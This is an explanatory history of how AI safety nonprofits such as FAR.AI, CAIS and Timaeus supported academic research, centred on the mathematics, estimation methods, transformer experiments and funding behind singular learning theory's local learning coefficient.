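FAR.AI explained part of this change in *2023 Alignment Research Updates*. It said it wanted agendas too large for individual academics and too early for most companies, and that its structure let it explore several and then pursue the best at scale. Pursuing an agenda at scale is a reason to keep engineers on it for years. In December 2023, FAR.AI added that it wished it could support more agendas, but its researchers and engineers had limited time. It wanted up to five more technical staff but had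 secured only enough money to be comfortable hiring one or two.

FAR does not seem to have said that lending engineers worked badly, and any other reason for the change is guesswork. One possibility is that researchers who had used the engineers joined FAR themselves. Gleave was a doctoral student when FAR launched and its chief executive by the end of 2023, so at least one research lead came in-house by graduating. Another is that engineers became researchers, as Tseng did, and an organization has less reason to lend out people who can run its own projects. Money may have mattered too. Philanthropists were willing to fund a research programme, while there is no public sign that FAR ever began charging labs for engineers' time. The careers of the people involved give some support to the first two explanations, but the third rests mostly on an absence of public evidence.

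### Lending computers without engineers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, tried offering academics only computing power. In February 2023 it opened a free computing cluster for AI safety research. CAIS (2023) reported that by that November about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects and had produced 32 papers. By the end of 2024, the totals had reached about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from that year, according to CAIS (2024).

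These figures are much larger than FAR's 13 papers, but FAR counted research its staff had helped to do, whereas CAIS counted any paper that used its machines. The total also includes CAIS's own work, such as MACHIAVELLI, a test of whether AI agents behave ethically. A survey gives a better indication of the cluster's value. Of the labs that replied, 70% said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had sped them up significantly. As with BERI's survey, the respondents were receiving a free service, and CAIS did not report how many replied.

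The cluster has 256 A100 GPUs. An equal split among 63 projects would give each about four, the median number in the accepted papers that Hao and colleagues studied. Sharing helps mainly because a project can use many more for a short time. At Wang and colleagues' conversion rates, the whole cluster could have trained the ring adversary in under three days if the work divided evenly among the GPUs.

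Projects that use the cluster still need someone to write their software. The Center for AI Safety has a team that supports users, but this is not the same as giving each project an engineer. The professors on its list of users work mostly in computer science or machine learning, and none is in a mathematics department. Krueger, whose lab had tried out FAR's engineers, is one of the cluster's users. A computer science or machine learning group may need only the hardware, but a group of pure mathematicians would first need someone who could turn a definition into a program.

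Computing power is also scarce. In *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it had reserved places mainly for professors because capacity was limited. By April 2025 it had stopped taking applications, and by September it was accepting new outside users again, but only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences.

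## What the Melbourne mathematicians supplied: a measure of model complexity and a way to estimate it

The University of Melbourne mathematicians wrote their first programs before they had an engineering partner. By October 2023, when the nonprofit Timaeus launched, they had a way to measure the complexity of a trained network, code to estimate it, and a small experiment whose results largely agreed with the theory.

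The group's senior members were Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei, both then in the university's School of Mathematics and Statistics. Murfet had published dozens of articles in fields including mathematical physics and algebraic geometry, according to a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations. Singular learning theory (SLT) relies heavily on algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that equations define, including sharp points and places where a curve crosses itself. Wei has since moved to Monash University. Two students, Edmund Lau and Zhongtian Chen, were lead authors of the group's main papers from 2023.

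Watanabe had defined SLT's measure of complexity in 2001 and published a book on the theory in 2009, but few neural network researchers used it. Murfet, Wei and colleagues wrote *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) to get more of them to use it.

### Why neural networks are singular

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and a small change to the parameters in any direction changes the predictions in proportion. A straight line is regular, because changing its slope or height always gives a different line. A model that fails either condition is singular.

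Neural networks fail both. The common ReLU rule, for example, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. If someone doubles every weight going into a unit that uses this rule and halves every weight coming out, the network's output stays the same. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A large network has thousands of units, so there are thousands of ways to change its parameters without changing what it does.

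Murfet and colleagues point out that the derivation of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models, assumes a regular model. The criterion penalizes a model with d parameters by (d/2) log n, where n is the number of data points and log is the natural logarithm. By that standard, a network with millions of parameters would almost never be worth using. For singular models, Watanabe had proved that the penalty is instead λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, which is never more than d/2 and is often much less.

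### Complexity as a volume

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely a model's parameters must be set to keep its loss near the minimum. The loss measures how badly the model fits the data. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

With one parameter, the volume is a length. If the loss is w², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so the length is 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first length from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The w⁴ minimum is flatter and tolerates less precise parameters, which makes it simpler by SLT's measure.

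If d parameters each contribute a squared term to the loss, the volume shrinks as ε^(d/2), so λ has the textbook value of d/2. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. So 2λ can be read as an effective number of parameters, although it need not be a whole number. When the tolerance is already small, halving it adds about λ bits to the information needed to specify the parameters.

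Watanabe's λ describes the whole space of possible parameters, but training ends in one small part of it. The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same definition to a small ball around a particular point w*. In practice, researchers estimate the LLC, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains.

"Simple" here means easy for a particular model to represent, which may not match the ordinary idea of simplicity. Suppose a model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and mixes two functions, giving weight w⁸ to a plain copy of the input and 1 − w⁸ to a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model is almost entirely the lookup table, w can change a lot before the output changes much, so the lookup table has λ = 1/16. The plain copy, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2. This contrived example shows that a low λ does not guarantee a sensible solution.

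### When a more complex solution wins

SLT describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which gives every parameter setting a probability instead of choosing one. Settings with lower loss get more probability, and the preference grows stronger as data accumulate. The total probability of a region depends on how low its loss gets and on how much of its volume comes close to that minimum. For large n, Watanabe's result says that the learner favours the region with the smallest value of

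nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region. This quantity is an approximation to the free energy, a term borrowed from physics.

Suppose solution A has L = 0.010 and λ = 20, while solution B fits better but is more complex, with L = 0.008 and λ = 50. B saves 0.002 for every data point and pays an extra 30 log n for its complexity. The savings grow in proportion to n, but the penalty grows much more slowly, so B must eventually win:

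| Data points | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 284 | 541 | A |
| 100,000 | 1,230 | 1,376 | A |
| 182,000 | 2,062 | 2,062 | Roughly even |
| 1,000,000 | 10,276 | 8,691 | B |

The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on differences in free energy. At 180,000 data points the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of A, and at 184,000 they are about 75 to 1 in favour of B. SLT researchers call such a switch a phase transition, like water turning to ice. Exactly when it happens also depends on smaller terms that the formula leaves out, which matter most when there is little data.

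The learning coefficient also affects predictions. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true pattern exactly, the idealized learner's average error on new data is about λ/n. An ordinary network follows a single path downhill during training, so neither result applies to it directly.

### Turning the definition into an estimator

Calculating λ exactly requires difficult algebraic geometry even for small networks. In 2020 Murfet and colleagues estimated it for a network with 21 parameters, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a space by taking random steps. Their estimates rose from 0.53 to 0.56 as the function to be learned became more complicated, and all were far below 10.5, the value for a regular model of that size. The rise agreed with the theory but was weak evidence, because most of the estimates had standard deviations of about 0.025.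 The researchers listed estimation for large networks as an open problem and noted that MCMC would not scale to them.

Lau, Murfet and Wei published a solution in August 2023. The current version of their paper is Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), *The Local Learning Coefficient*, because two Timaeus researchers, Zach Furman and George Wang, later joined as authors. The estimator is

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

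E[L(w)] is the average loss over many random parameter settings near w*. If it is much higher than L(w*), the parameters must be set precisely, so the model is complex.

The LessWrong post *Learning coefficient estimation the details* explains that measuring a volume directly is impractical with many parameters. The average loss contains the same information, so the method draws parameter settings at random, each with a probability proportional to e^(−nβ × excess loss), where excess loss is the loss above the minimum. There is more volume at higher excess loss, but the exponential makes those settings less likely. If the volume follows ε^λ, the two effects together give an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ.

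This holds in the two one-parameter examples. With 1,000 data points, β is about 0.145 and nβ is about 145. For a loss of w², the average excess loss is about 0.0035, and multiplying it by 145 gives 0.5. For w⁴, it is about 0.0017, which gives 0.25. The choice of β comes from a 2013 result by Watanabe, which shows that n times the average loss at that value agrees with the free energy in its two main terms.

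Lau and colleagues drew the settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh had introduced in 2011. Ordinary MCMC typically needs the whole training set at every step. SGLD uses a small random batch, so each step costs about as much as a step of normal training. Starting at w*, it repeatedly changes the parameters by

−(s/2) × [nβ × (gradient of the batch's loss) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise.

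The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the first term moves the parameters the opposite way, to reduce the loss. The second term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise, which has variance s, keeps them moving. The program records the loss at each step and averages these values.

The theory fixes β, but the user has to choose everything else. The table gives the main choices and the values that the Melbourne group used for a network that recognizes handwritten digits:

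| Setting | Problem if too small | Problem if too large | Value for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size, s | The parameters barely move and the estimate is too low | The loss can grow until it exceeds the largest number the computer can store | 0.00001 |
| Pull towards w*, γ | The parameters wander to another region, and the estimate can even be negative | The pull overwhelms the loss, so the estimate no longer reflects the model | 100 |
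| Number of steps | The estimate is too low and varies more between runs | The run wastes compute | 400 |

The user also chooses the size of each batch (512 images here) and how many times to repeat the run to check its stability (four). Later versions of the method discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, which means choosing how many to discard. The settings also interact, since a smaller step size avoids runaway losses but takes more steps to explore the same region.

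The digit network had 1,863,690 parameters and an estimated LLC of about 1,000. A regular model of that size would have an LLC of about 930,000. The gap is so large that the network is almost certainly far simpler than its parameter count implies, but the estimate may be too low. In longer runs, the group's estimates kept rising, though they may have been approaching a limit. There was no exact value to check them against.

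Measuring the network also took far more computation than training it. The group trained it for 200 passes through 60,000 images, or about 23,000 steps, and measured it after every pass. Each measurement used four runs of 400 steps, so the measurements took 320,000 steps in total, about 14 times as many as the training. The group then repeated the experiment with 80 random starting points. A mathematics department could do this for a small network, but the same procedure would take a great deal of computation for a large language model.

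### Tests against known values

To check the estimator, the group needed models simple enough to have a known λ. They used models with two parameters, in which the output is the input multiplied by an expression such as w₁w₂², plus noise. Each test used 1,000 artificial data points and 10,000 sampling steps. These are four of the results, alongside estimates from slower, conventional MCMC:

| Expression | True λ | Conventional MCMC | SGLD (step size 0.0005) |
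|---|---|---|---|
| w₁w₂³ | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| w₁w₂² | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| w₁w₂ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| w₁ | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Every estimate in the table is too low, and the worst SGLD result is 44% below the true value. Conventional MCMC also gave low estimates, so SGLD cannot be the only cause. The exact free energy for w₁w₂ includes a log log n term that the estimator omits. This omission probably accounts for part of the error for that expression, because 1,000 data points are too few to make the term negligible.

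The estimates still separate simple models from complex ones reasonably well. In all 12 cases the group tried, including some with different prior probabilities, the estimates rose broadly in line with the true values. Comparing two models, or one model at two points in training, is therefore safer than relying on a single estimate, provided the sampler's settings stay the same.

Other researchers soon tried the method on a small network that adds numbers modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by that prime. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reports that the results were a pleasant surprise, apart from a small and roughly constant multiplicative error. Such an error does little harm to comparisons between estimates.

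The published version, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), includes much larger tests, on networks of up to 100 million parameters whose λ is known because they contain only linear operations. But according to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), no one has yet proved that SGLD converges to the right answer on such problems.

### Phase transitions in a toy model

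Two months after the estimator appeared, the group published *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023). The experiment was on phase transitions in a tiny network that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had described in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to store them in.

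In the main experiment, the network receives six numbers, only one of them nonzero, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its 18 parameters are two weights for each input, which can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page, and an adjustable offset for each output. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular arrangements of the arrows are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. In one arrangement, the arrows point to the corners of a hexagon. In another, five point to the corners of a pentagon and the network effectively ignores the sixth input.

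The LLC of each shape is half its number of effective parameters, which are the independent directions in which the loss changes. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the hexagon has 17 effective parameters and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth input's two weights and its offset can also vary without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 effective parameters and λ = 7. The hexagon has a higher LLC but about 30% lower loss, so the two shapes are a small-scale example of the trade-off between A and B. The pentagon should be more probable when there is little data, and the hexagon when there is a lot.

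The free energy formula predicted a switch at about 600 data points. Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets of each size and sampled the idealized learner's preferred settings with conventional MCMC, which is practical with 18 parameters. The switch occurred between 600 and 700, which is impressive for a formula that is strictly valid only as the number of data points grows without limit. The comparison was less reliable below 400 data points, where the shapes were hard for a program to identify. Because the values of λ were exact, the experiment tested the theory and not the new estimator.

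Theory guided the choice of experiment here, because without Watanabe's formula the researchers would have had little reason to look for a sudden change from pentagons to hexagons at a particular number of data points.

Chen and colleagues then used the estimator to follow ordinary training. They fixed the dataset at 1,000 points and started the network near a simple four-cornered arrangement, which made transitions easier to see. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC rose sharply at each drop. The network moved from simple solutions that fit badly to complex ones that fit well, much as the idealized learner does when it receives more data.

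The resemblance doesn't prove that the processes are the same. An idealized learner can jump to any region as data accumulate, but ordinary training has to get there step by step, and a barrier of high loss may block it. Chen and colleagues never saw ordinary training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition that SLT had predicted well. They proposed a weaker connection, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis," under which, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the idealized learner makes the same switch at some number of data points. Their analysis supported this for most observed transitions but was inconclusive for two.

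The estimator had problems too. It gave negative values for some of the simplest arrangements, although λ is always positive, and correcting them would have required more tuning. It still ranked the arrangements correctly.

### What was missing for language models

Chen and colleagues wrote that the estimator could in principle track the training of any network, up to large language models, but nobody in the group had yet published a test on one. Size was only one obstacle, since the digit network already had almost two million parameters and the first small language model that Timaeus and Melbourne studied would have about three million. The group also had no evidence from the digit network that its estimated LLC was accurate or that a change in it meant a new ability had appeared.

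In the toy model, Chen and colleagues could draw the arrows and see what had changed when the LLC jumped. A language model cannot be drawn this way, so researchers who saw a jump would have to examine the model's behaviour and internal parts to find out what it had learned, then check that the sampler's settings had not caused the jump. They would also have no known λ for calibration. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) notes that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss. Researchers want to apply the estimator throughout training, when a network is usually not at a minimum.

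In their Manifund proposal, Murfet and three collaborators asked for money for six months' work to fill these gaps. They planned to finish analysing the toy model and to analyse induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They would then look for phase transitions in other networks whose internal structure was already partly understood. They divided the work into papers and said they had a shortlist of outside researchers to hire.

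Timaeus later acknowledged that the estimator and toy-model papers were "mostly/entirely completed" before its launch, so they don't show what its engineers could do. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, two of Murfet's collaborators on the proposal who became members of Timaeus's core team, were already close to the research. The proposal mentions preliminary work on the toy model from a summit that its team ran in 2023, and Chen and colleagues thank Hoogland for his feedback. Hoogland and van Wingerden also wrote *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* to explain the estimator to alignment researchers, and released a software library with examples.

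The dates are also a rough baseline for the group's pace. Murfet and colleagues wrote in October 2020 that there was no estimator for large networks, and the Melbourne group published one 34 months later. The toy-model paper followed within two months, but work on it had begun before the estimator was published.

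## How Melbourne and Timaeus divided the work, 2023 to early 2025

Timaeus grew out of a 2023 summit on singular learning theory (SLT) and alignment. Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden ran it with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London. According to their Manifund proposal, about 40 people attended in person and another 140 online. The summit led to a research agenda that the organizers called developmental interpretability. The plan was to follow a network through training and look for the moments when new internal structure forms, whereas researchers usually examine a network after training.

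The four organizers had no other funding when they applied to Manifund for their six-month project, and they received $142,000. Evan Hubinger, one of the main donors, had supervised Hoogland in a training programme for alignment researchers and became an adviser to Timaeus. He had also evaluated BERI's application for the Seldonian library. Timaeus launched in late October 2023 and later reported starting with four people and $145,000.

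### A mathematician on both sides

Murfet kept his post at the University of Melbourne but was also closely involved in Timaeus. The Manifund proposal lists him as a core team member. Some versions of the launch post list him as research director, while in another Timaeus says only that he established the agenda it was contributing to. On the joint papers, he lists only Melbourne as his affiliation.

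In the comments on the launch post, Murfet wrote that he had plenty of experience running an academic group but that building an institution was "a next-level problem". He was asking colleagues at Melbourne for advice, but because Timaeus was "not a purely academic org", their experience covered only part of what he needed to know.

Murfet's double role made this arrangement different from the earlier ones. Thomas received an engineer from BERI, and FAR chose which outside agendas its staff would work on. Timaeus existed to test Murfet's ideas, so he didn't have to persuade a separate organization that they were worth testing.

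Timaeus promised a "full stack" approach, from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments, rather than presenting itself as an engineering service. It also spent part of its time on conferences and talks to draw other scientists into the field. Hoogland, the executive director, and van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances, both had master's degrees in theoretical physics. Van Wingerden had also been the chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. The team worked remotely, and a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, provided its legal and financial structure.

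### Developmental stages in two small transformers

The first joint experiment on a language model appeared in February 2024, six months after the estimator and four months after the launch. Work on it had begun by the time of the launch discussion, where Murfet mentioned that the group was examining induction heads. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

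One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. It had two layers, each with eight attention heads, the components that let a transformer use earlier words when it predicts the next one. The other had about 50,000 parameters. It received pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and had to predict the output for a new input. The rule changed with every sequence of pairs, so the model had to work it out from the examples, which is known as in-context learning.

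Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of each model at many points in training. They smoothed the resulting curve and marked a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off. They called the periods between boundaries developmental stages, and then looked for changes in what the model did and how its parts worked during each one. These are the results for the language model:

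| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads begin to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer, and in-context learning improves |
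| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The last two kinds of head work together. When a text mentions "Daniel Murfet", a first-layer head records that "Murfet" came after "Daniel". If "Daniel" appears again, an induction head uses that record to predict "Murfet". Researchers at Anthropic had already described this mechanism, so Hoogland and colleagues knew what to look for.

The regression model also went through five stages. By step 1,000 it predicted roughly zero for everything, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. It learned to use them over the next 39,000 steps. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. Its LLC fell over this period, as many of the weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suspected the zeroed weights explained part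 of the fall, because the output no longer depended on many of the parameters, but a full explanation remained an open problem.

In both models, four of the five stages coincided with a change the researchers could interpret. This is encouraging, but they chose what to measure, and with enough measurements they would probably find some change in any period of training. Repeat runs with different random starting points went through similar stages, although later work found that some runs of the language model had no third stage. Hoogland and colleagues called their results preliminary and did not claim to have shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour.

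The paper has the clearest record of who did what. Murfet had the idea of using the LLC to divide training into stages and coordinated the project. Susan Wei advised on the assumptions behind the estimates and helped with the writing. Hoogland led the coding, experiments and analysis for the regression model, and George Wang, a Timaeus research assistant, did the same for the language model. Liam Carroll, an independent researcher, assisted Hoogland. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts led the writing of the final text and helped tune the regression experiments, working partly as an independent researcher, partly at Timaeus and partly at Oxford. Edmund Lau, the Melbourne student who had led the work on the estimator, gave advice but is not an author.

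This is close to the simple picture in which professors supply theory and a nonprofit supplies engineering. The engineers' time also seems to have mattered more than their hardware. Estimating the two-layer language model's LLC throughout training took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU, just over eight days. Many of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed could have run this on the hardware they had, even allowing for trial runs. Google supplied some of the computing power free through its TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers the company's own AI chips.

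### Measuring one attention head at a time

A single LLC for a whole network can show that something has changed, but not where. In October 2024 the collaborators published a way to narrow it down. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the measurement to one part of the network or one kind of data. (The lead author is George Wang, not the Tony Wang of the Go project.)

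The program measures one attention head by nudging only that head's weights and holding all the others fixed. To measure how much the head matters for computer code, it follows the same procedure but calculates the loss on code.

Wang and colleagues applied this to all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter language model. They had already sorted the heads by behaviour. Two focus on the previous token, one focuses on the current token, two are induction heads, and the other 11 mostly help predict common sequences of tokens. Heads of the same type had similarly shaped LLC curves, and a standard clustering program largely recovered the types from the curves alone. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC tended to have memorized more sequences, while those with a lower LLC tended to follow simpler procedures such as matching brackets.

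Code repeats names and syntax, so induction heads should have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary text, while heads that had memorized English phrases should have a lower one. Measurements on code matched both predictions. The two induction heads had almost equal LLCs on ordinary text but different ones on code, which suggested that one of them had specialized in code-like patterns. To check, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

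They also found a mechanism that nobody had described before. Early in training, heads in both layers separately memorize simple sequences. Some first-layer heads later forget part of what they learned and start passing information to the second layer, which can then handle harder patterns such as nested brackets. When the researchers disrupted the connection between the layers, predictions of nested brackets got worse.

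Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, and the usual tests of cluster quality were of little use with only eight curves per layer. Three more training runs produced broadly similar clusters, with a few heads in the wrong group. The researchers could not guarantee that any estimate was accurate, but they had reason to think the estimates put the heads in the right order.

A method that needs less computation gave some of the same information. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different text. Ranking the heads by the resulting damage gave almost the same order at the end of training as ranking them by LLC. The LLC separated some heads more clearly during training and has a firmer theoretical basis, but it may not be worth the extra computation for ranking the heads of a finished model.

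### General solutions that give way to memorized ones

The third experiment was closest to the Melbourne group's work on phase transitions. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, returned to the exercise with hidden linear rules, this time giving each transformer a fixed set of rules during training. They trained 24 transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters, on sets ranging from one rule to 32,768, plus one case with an unlimited supply.

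A transformer can do well on this exercise by memorizing the training rules and working out which one best fits the examples, or by learning ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for new rules. Memorizing gives slightly better predictions on the training rules but fails on new ones. The question was which solution the transformers would learn, and whether they would keep it.

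Transformers trained on up to 128 rules ended up behaving like memorizers, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, the general method. Those trained on between 16 and 128 rules first moved towards ridge regression, then away from it. With 64 rules, for example, the error on new rules was lowest at step 9,200 of 150,000 and then rose as the model specialized.

Earlier researchers had seen this happen, and SLT explains it by the same trade-off as the switch from pentagon to hexagon. Here the general solution is the simpler but less accurate one. The advantage of memorizing also depends on the number of rules. With few rules, the memorized solution is both simpler and more accurate, so there is no reason to learn the general one first. The memorized solution becomes complex when there are many rules, and it is only slightly more accurate.

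Carroll and colleagues tested this by estimating the LLC of the finished transformers. The memorizers' LLC rose with the number of rules, and passed that of the general solution at about the point where transformers began to learn that solution temporarily. This is good qualitative support for the theory. But the memorizers' LLC unexpectedly stopped rising beyond 32 rules, and transformers with 362 or more rules never switched to memorizing, although the theory implies that memorizing should eventually win. The researchers could not say whether those transformers needed more training, lacked the capacity to memorize so many rules, or differed from the idealized learner in some other way.

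Each training run took three to four hours on Google's chips, and estimating the LLC took roughly another hour. A university group with access to the same programme could have run all the experiments.

### How far the simple picture holds

By 2024 the nonprofit was supplying most of the authors. The table lists affiliations for the three experiments above and for Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, which tested the estimator on much larger networks:

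| Paper | Timaeus | Melbourne | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and Lau | Zach Furman | Edmund Lau | None |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Jesse Hoogland, George Wang, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts (also Oxford) | Daniel Murfet | Liam Carroll (independent), Susan Wei (Monash) |
| Wang and colleagues | George Wang, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Zach Furman | Daniel Murfet | None |
| Carroll and colleagues | Liam Carroll (also Gradient Institute), Jesse Hoogland | Daniel Murfet | Matthew Farrugia-Roberts (Oxford) |

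Timaeus authors led three of the papers and shared the lead on the fourth. Murfet was the only Melbourne author on the three transformer papers, so the theory group in these experiments was largely one mathematician, advised by his students and Wei.

But the students did engineering as well as theory. Lau and Furman contributed equally to their paper. Carroll and colleagues chose their sampling settings with help from *Hyperparameter tuning for local learning coefficient estimation*, a Melbourne master's thesis that A. K. Xu finished in May 2024. Choosing those settings is fiddly work that a theory group might be expected to leave to a nonprofit.

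Timaeus staff probably contributed to the theory too. Four of the five authors who introduced the LLC for single heads worked there, though the author list doesn't show who had the idea. Hoogland and van Wingerden had been explaining SLT to other researchers since before Timaeus launched, so they didn't depend on others to specify their work. Unlike BERI's engineer for the Seldonian Toolkit, they had to understand the theory to interpret their own measurements.

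Independent researchers blur the boundary further. When Timaeus launched, it listed Carroll and Furman as independent collaborators and Farrugia-Roberts as an assistant in David Krueger's Cambridge laboratory. All three later gave Timaeus as an affiliation on at least one paper. Lightspeed Grants supported Carroll's work on the developmental stages, private individuals sponsored part of Farrugia-Roberts's, and Hoogland and Wang did some of theirs on a fellowship. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Furman. Timaeus's own budget therefore understates what the early experiments cost.

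### From linear networks to models with billions of parameters

The Melbourne group had run tests against exact values in two-parameter models, and Furman and Lau extended these tests to networks of a realistic size. They used deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices give the same result, so the geometry of its loss is complicated. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently worked out the exact learning coefficient for these networks.

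Furman and Lau generated linear networks of random depth and layer width, with up to 100 million parameters. The estimates agreed well with the exact values from Aoyagi's formula. On small ReLU networks, where no exact value was available, the estimator gave almost the same values as slower, conventional sampling. Its speed advantage grew as they increased the dataset from 100 points to 100,000.

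The linear test is impressive, but deep linear networks are a relatively easy case. *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that the learning coefficient of a deep linear network is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best solutions. In other networks it can be lower. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction but a coefficient of 1/4 instead of 1/2. An estimator could do well on every linear network and still be wrong about the flatter minima that other networks can have.

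For nonlinear networks, researchers have to rely on indirect checks. When Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer image-recognition network, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries each training step further in the direction of earlier ones) all lowered the estimated LLC and made the network more accurate on new images. The estimates differed between the trained networks even though almost all of them had training losses near zero.

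Transformers brought more practical problems, starting with β, the one setting that theory had fixed. For a million data points, the theoretical value of β makes nβ about 72,000. This product controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and when it is that large, the sampler must take tiny steps to remain stable, and the random noise that makes it explore becomes too weak. Hoogland and colleagues therefore calculated nβ from the batch size of 100 instead of the size of the dataset, which reduced it to about 22. The sampler could then explore in fewer steps, but Watanabe's result no longer fully justified the estimate.

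Carroll and colleagues chose the other settings by trial and error. Following Xu's thesis, they tried many step sizes and looked for a range in which the estimate hardly changed. They also checked whether the sampler had settled. At 16 of 25 test points, the average loss drifted by less than 1% between the early and late parts of the run. A standard statistical test suggested that most runs were far from settled, but the researchers judged it oversensitive to tiny trends and disregarded it. That was reasonable for comparing models, though it leaves some doubt about the exact values.

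By February 2025, Timaeus reported that it could estimate the LLC of models with billions of parameters. It had wanted to do this for GPT-2 by the end of 2024. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. The engineers had to overcome three obstacles.

Memory was the most familiar problem. The sampler has to store the original parameters as well as the altered ones. Timaeus used standard techniques for training large models, which split the data or the model between several processors. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

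Timaeus found that a few hundred samples from each of a handful of runs often gave consistent results. The Melbourne group had used about as many for its much smaller digit network. Each sample from a larger model takes much more computation, but measuring a large model would have been impractical if the number of samples had also grown in proportion to the number of parameters.

Finally, the engineers needed a better way to choose settings, since trying every combination on a large model would take too much computation. They borrowed a method from RMSProp, a common training algorithm that takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have recently been large. This improved the results and made them less sensitive to the settings.

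These are substantial improvements, but consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. If every run stops too early, they can all produce similar estimates that are too low. Timaeus gave no error rates in its announcement.

The collaborators shared much of this work through devinterp, a software library that Hoogland and van Wingerden had started. Timaeus published it as a Python package with documentation and introductory notebooks. Wang and colleagues used it to measure attention heads without having to write a new sampler. Hoogland and colleagues also published a guide to tuning the sampler, with examples of common failures. The guide may be as useful to newcomers as the code, because a badly tuned sampler can return a plausible but wrong number.

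### More money, and a shortage of people to direct the work

Timaeus had six people in February 2024: three core members, two research assistants and a research lead. It wrote in its first progress update that its bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. It also wanted more money, and more compute so that it could work faster and on larger models. It had enough money to last until October and was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety.

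The early-career staff could run experiments faster than the existing leaders could plan and interpret them, the reverse of the problem that leads most professors to work with a nonprofit. Murfet was coordinating the work on developmental stages while holding a university post. Adding engineers would have given him more results to think about and more people to guide.

Money was probably part of the same problem, though, because an organization that pays below the market rate struggles most to attract experienced people, who have better offers. The update was also an appeal for staff and donations, so its diagnosis was not neutral. Still, if Timaeus lacked engineers, it had no obvious reason to name senior researchers instead.

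A year later, Timaeus had eight staff, expected to grow to as many as 12, and had about $2.5 million for 2025. That is roughly $208,000 for each of 12 people for the year, compared with about $36,000 each for the original six-month project. Timaeus had finished most of the experiments described here before it had that much money, so the early results depended more on a small, poorly paid team and free computing power than on large grants.

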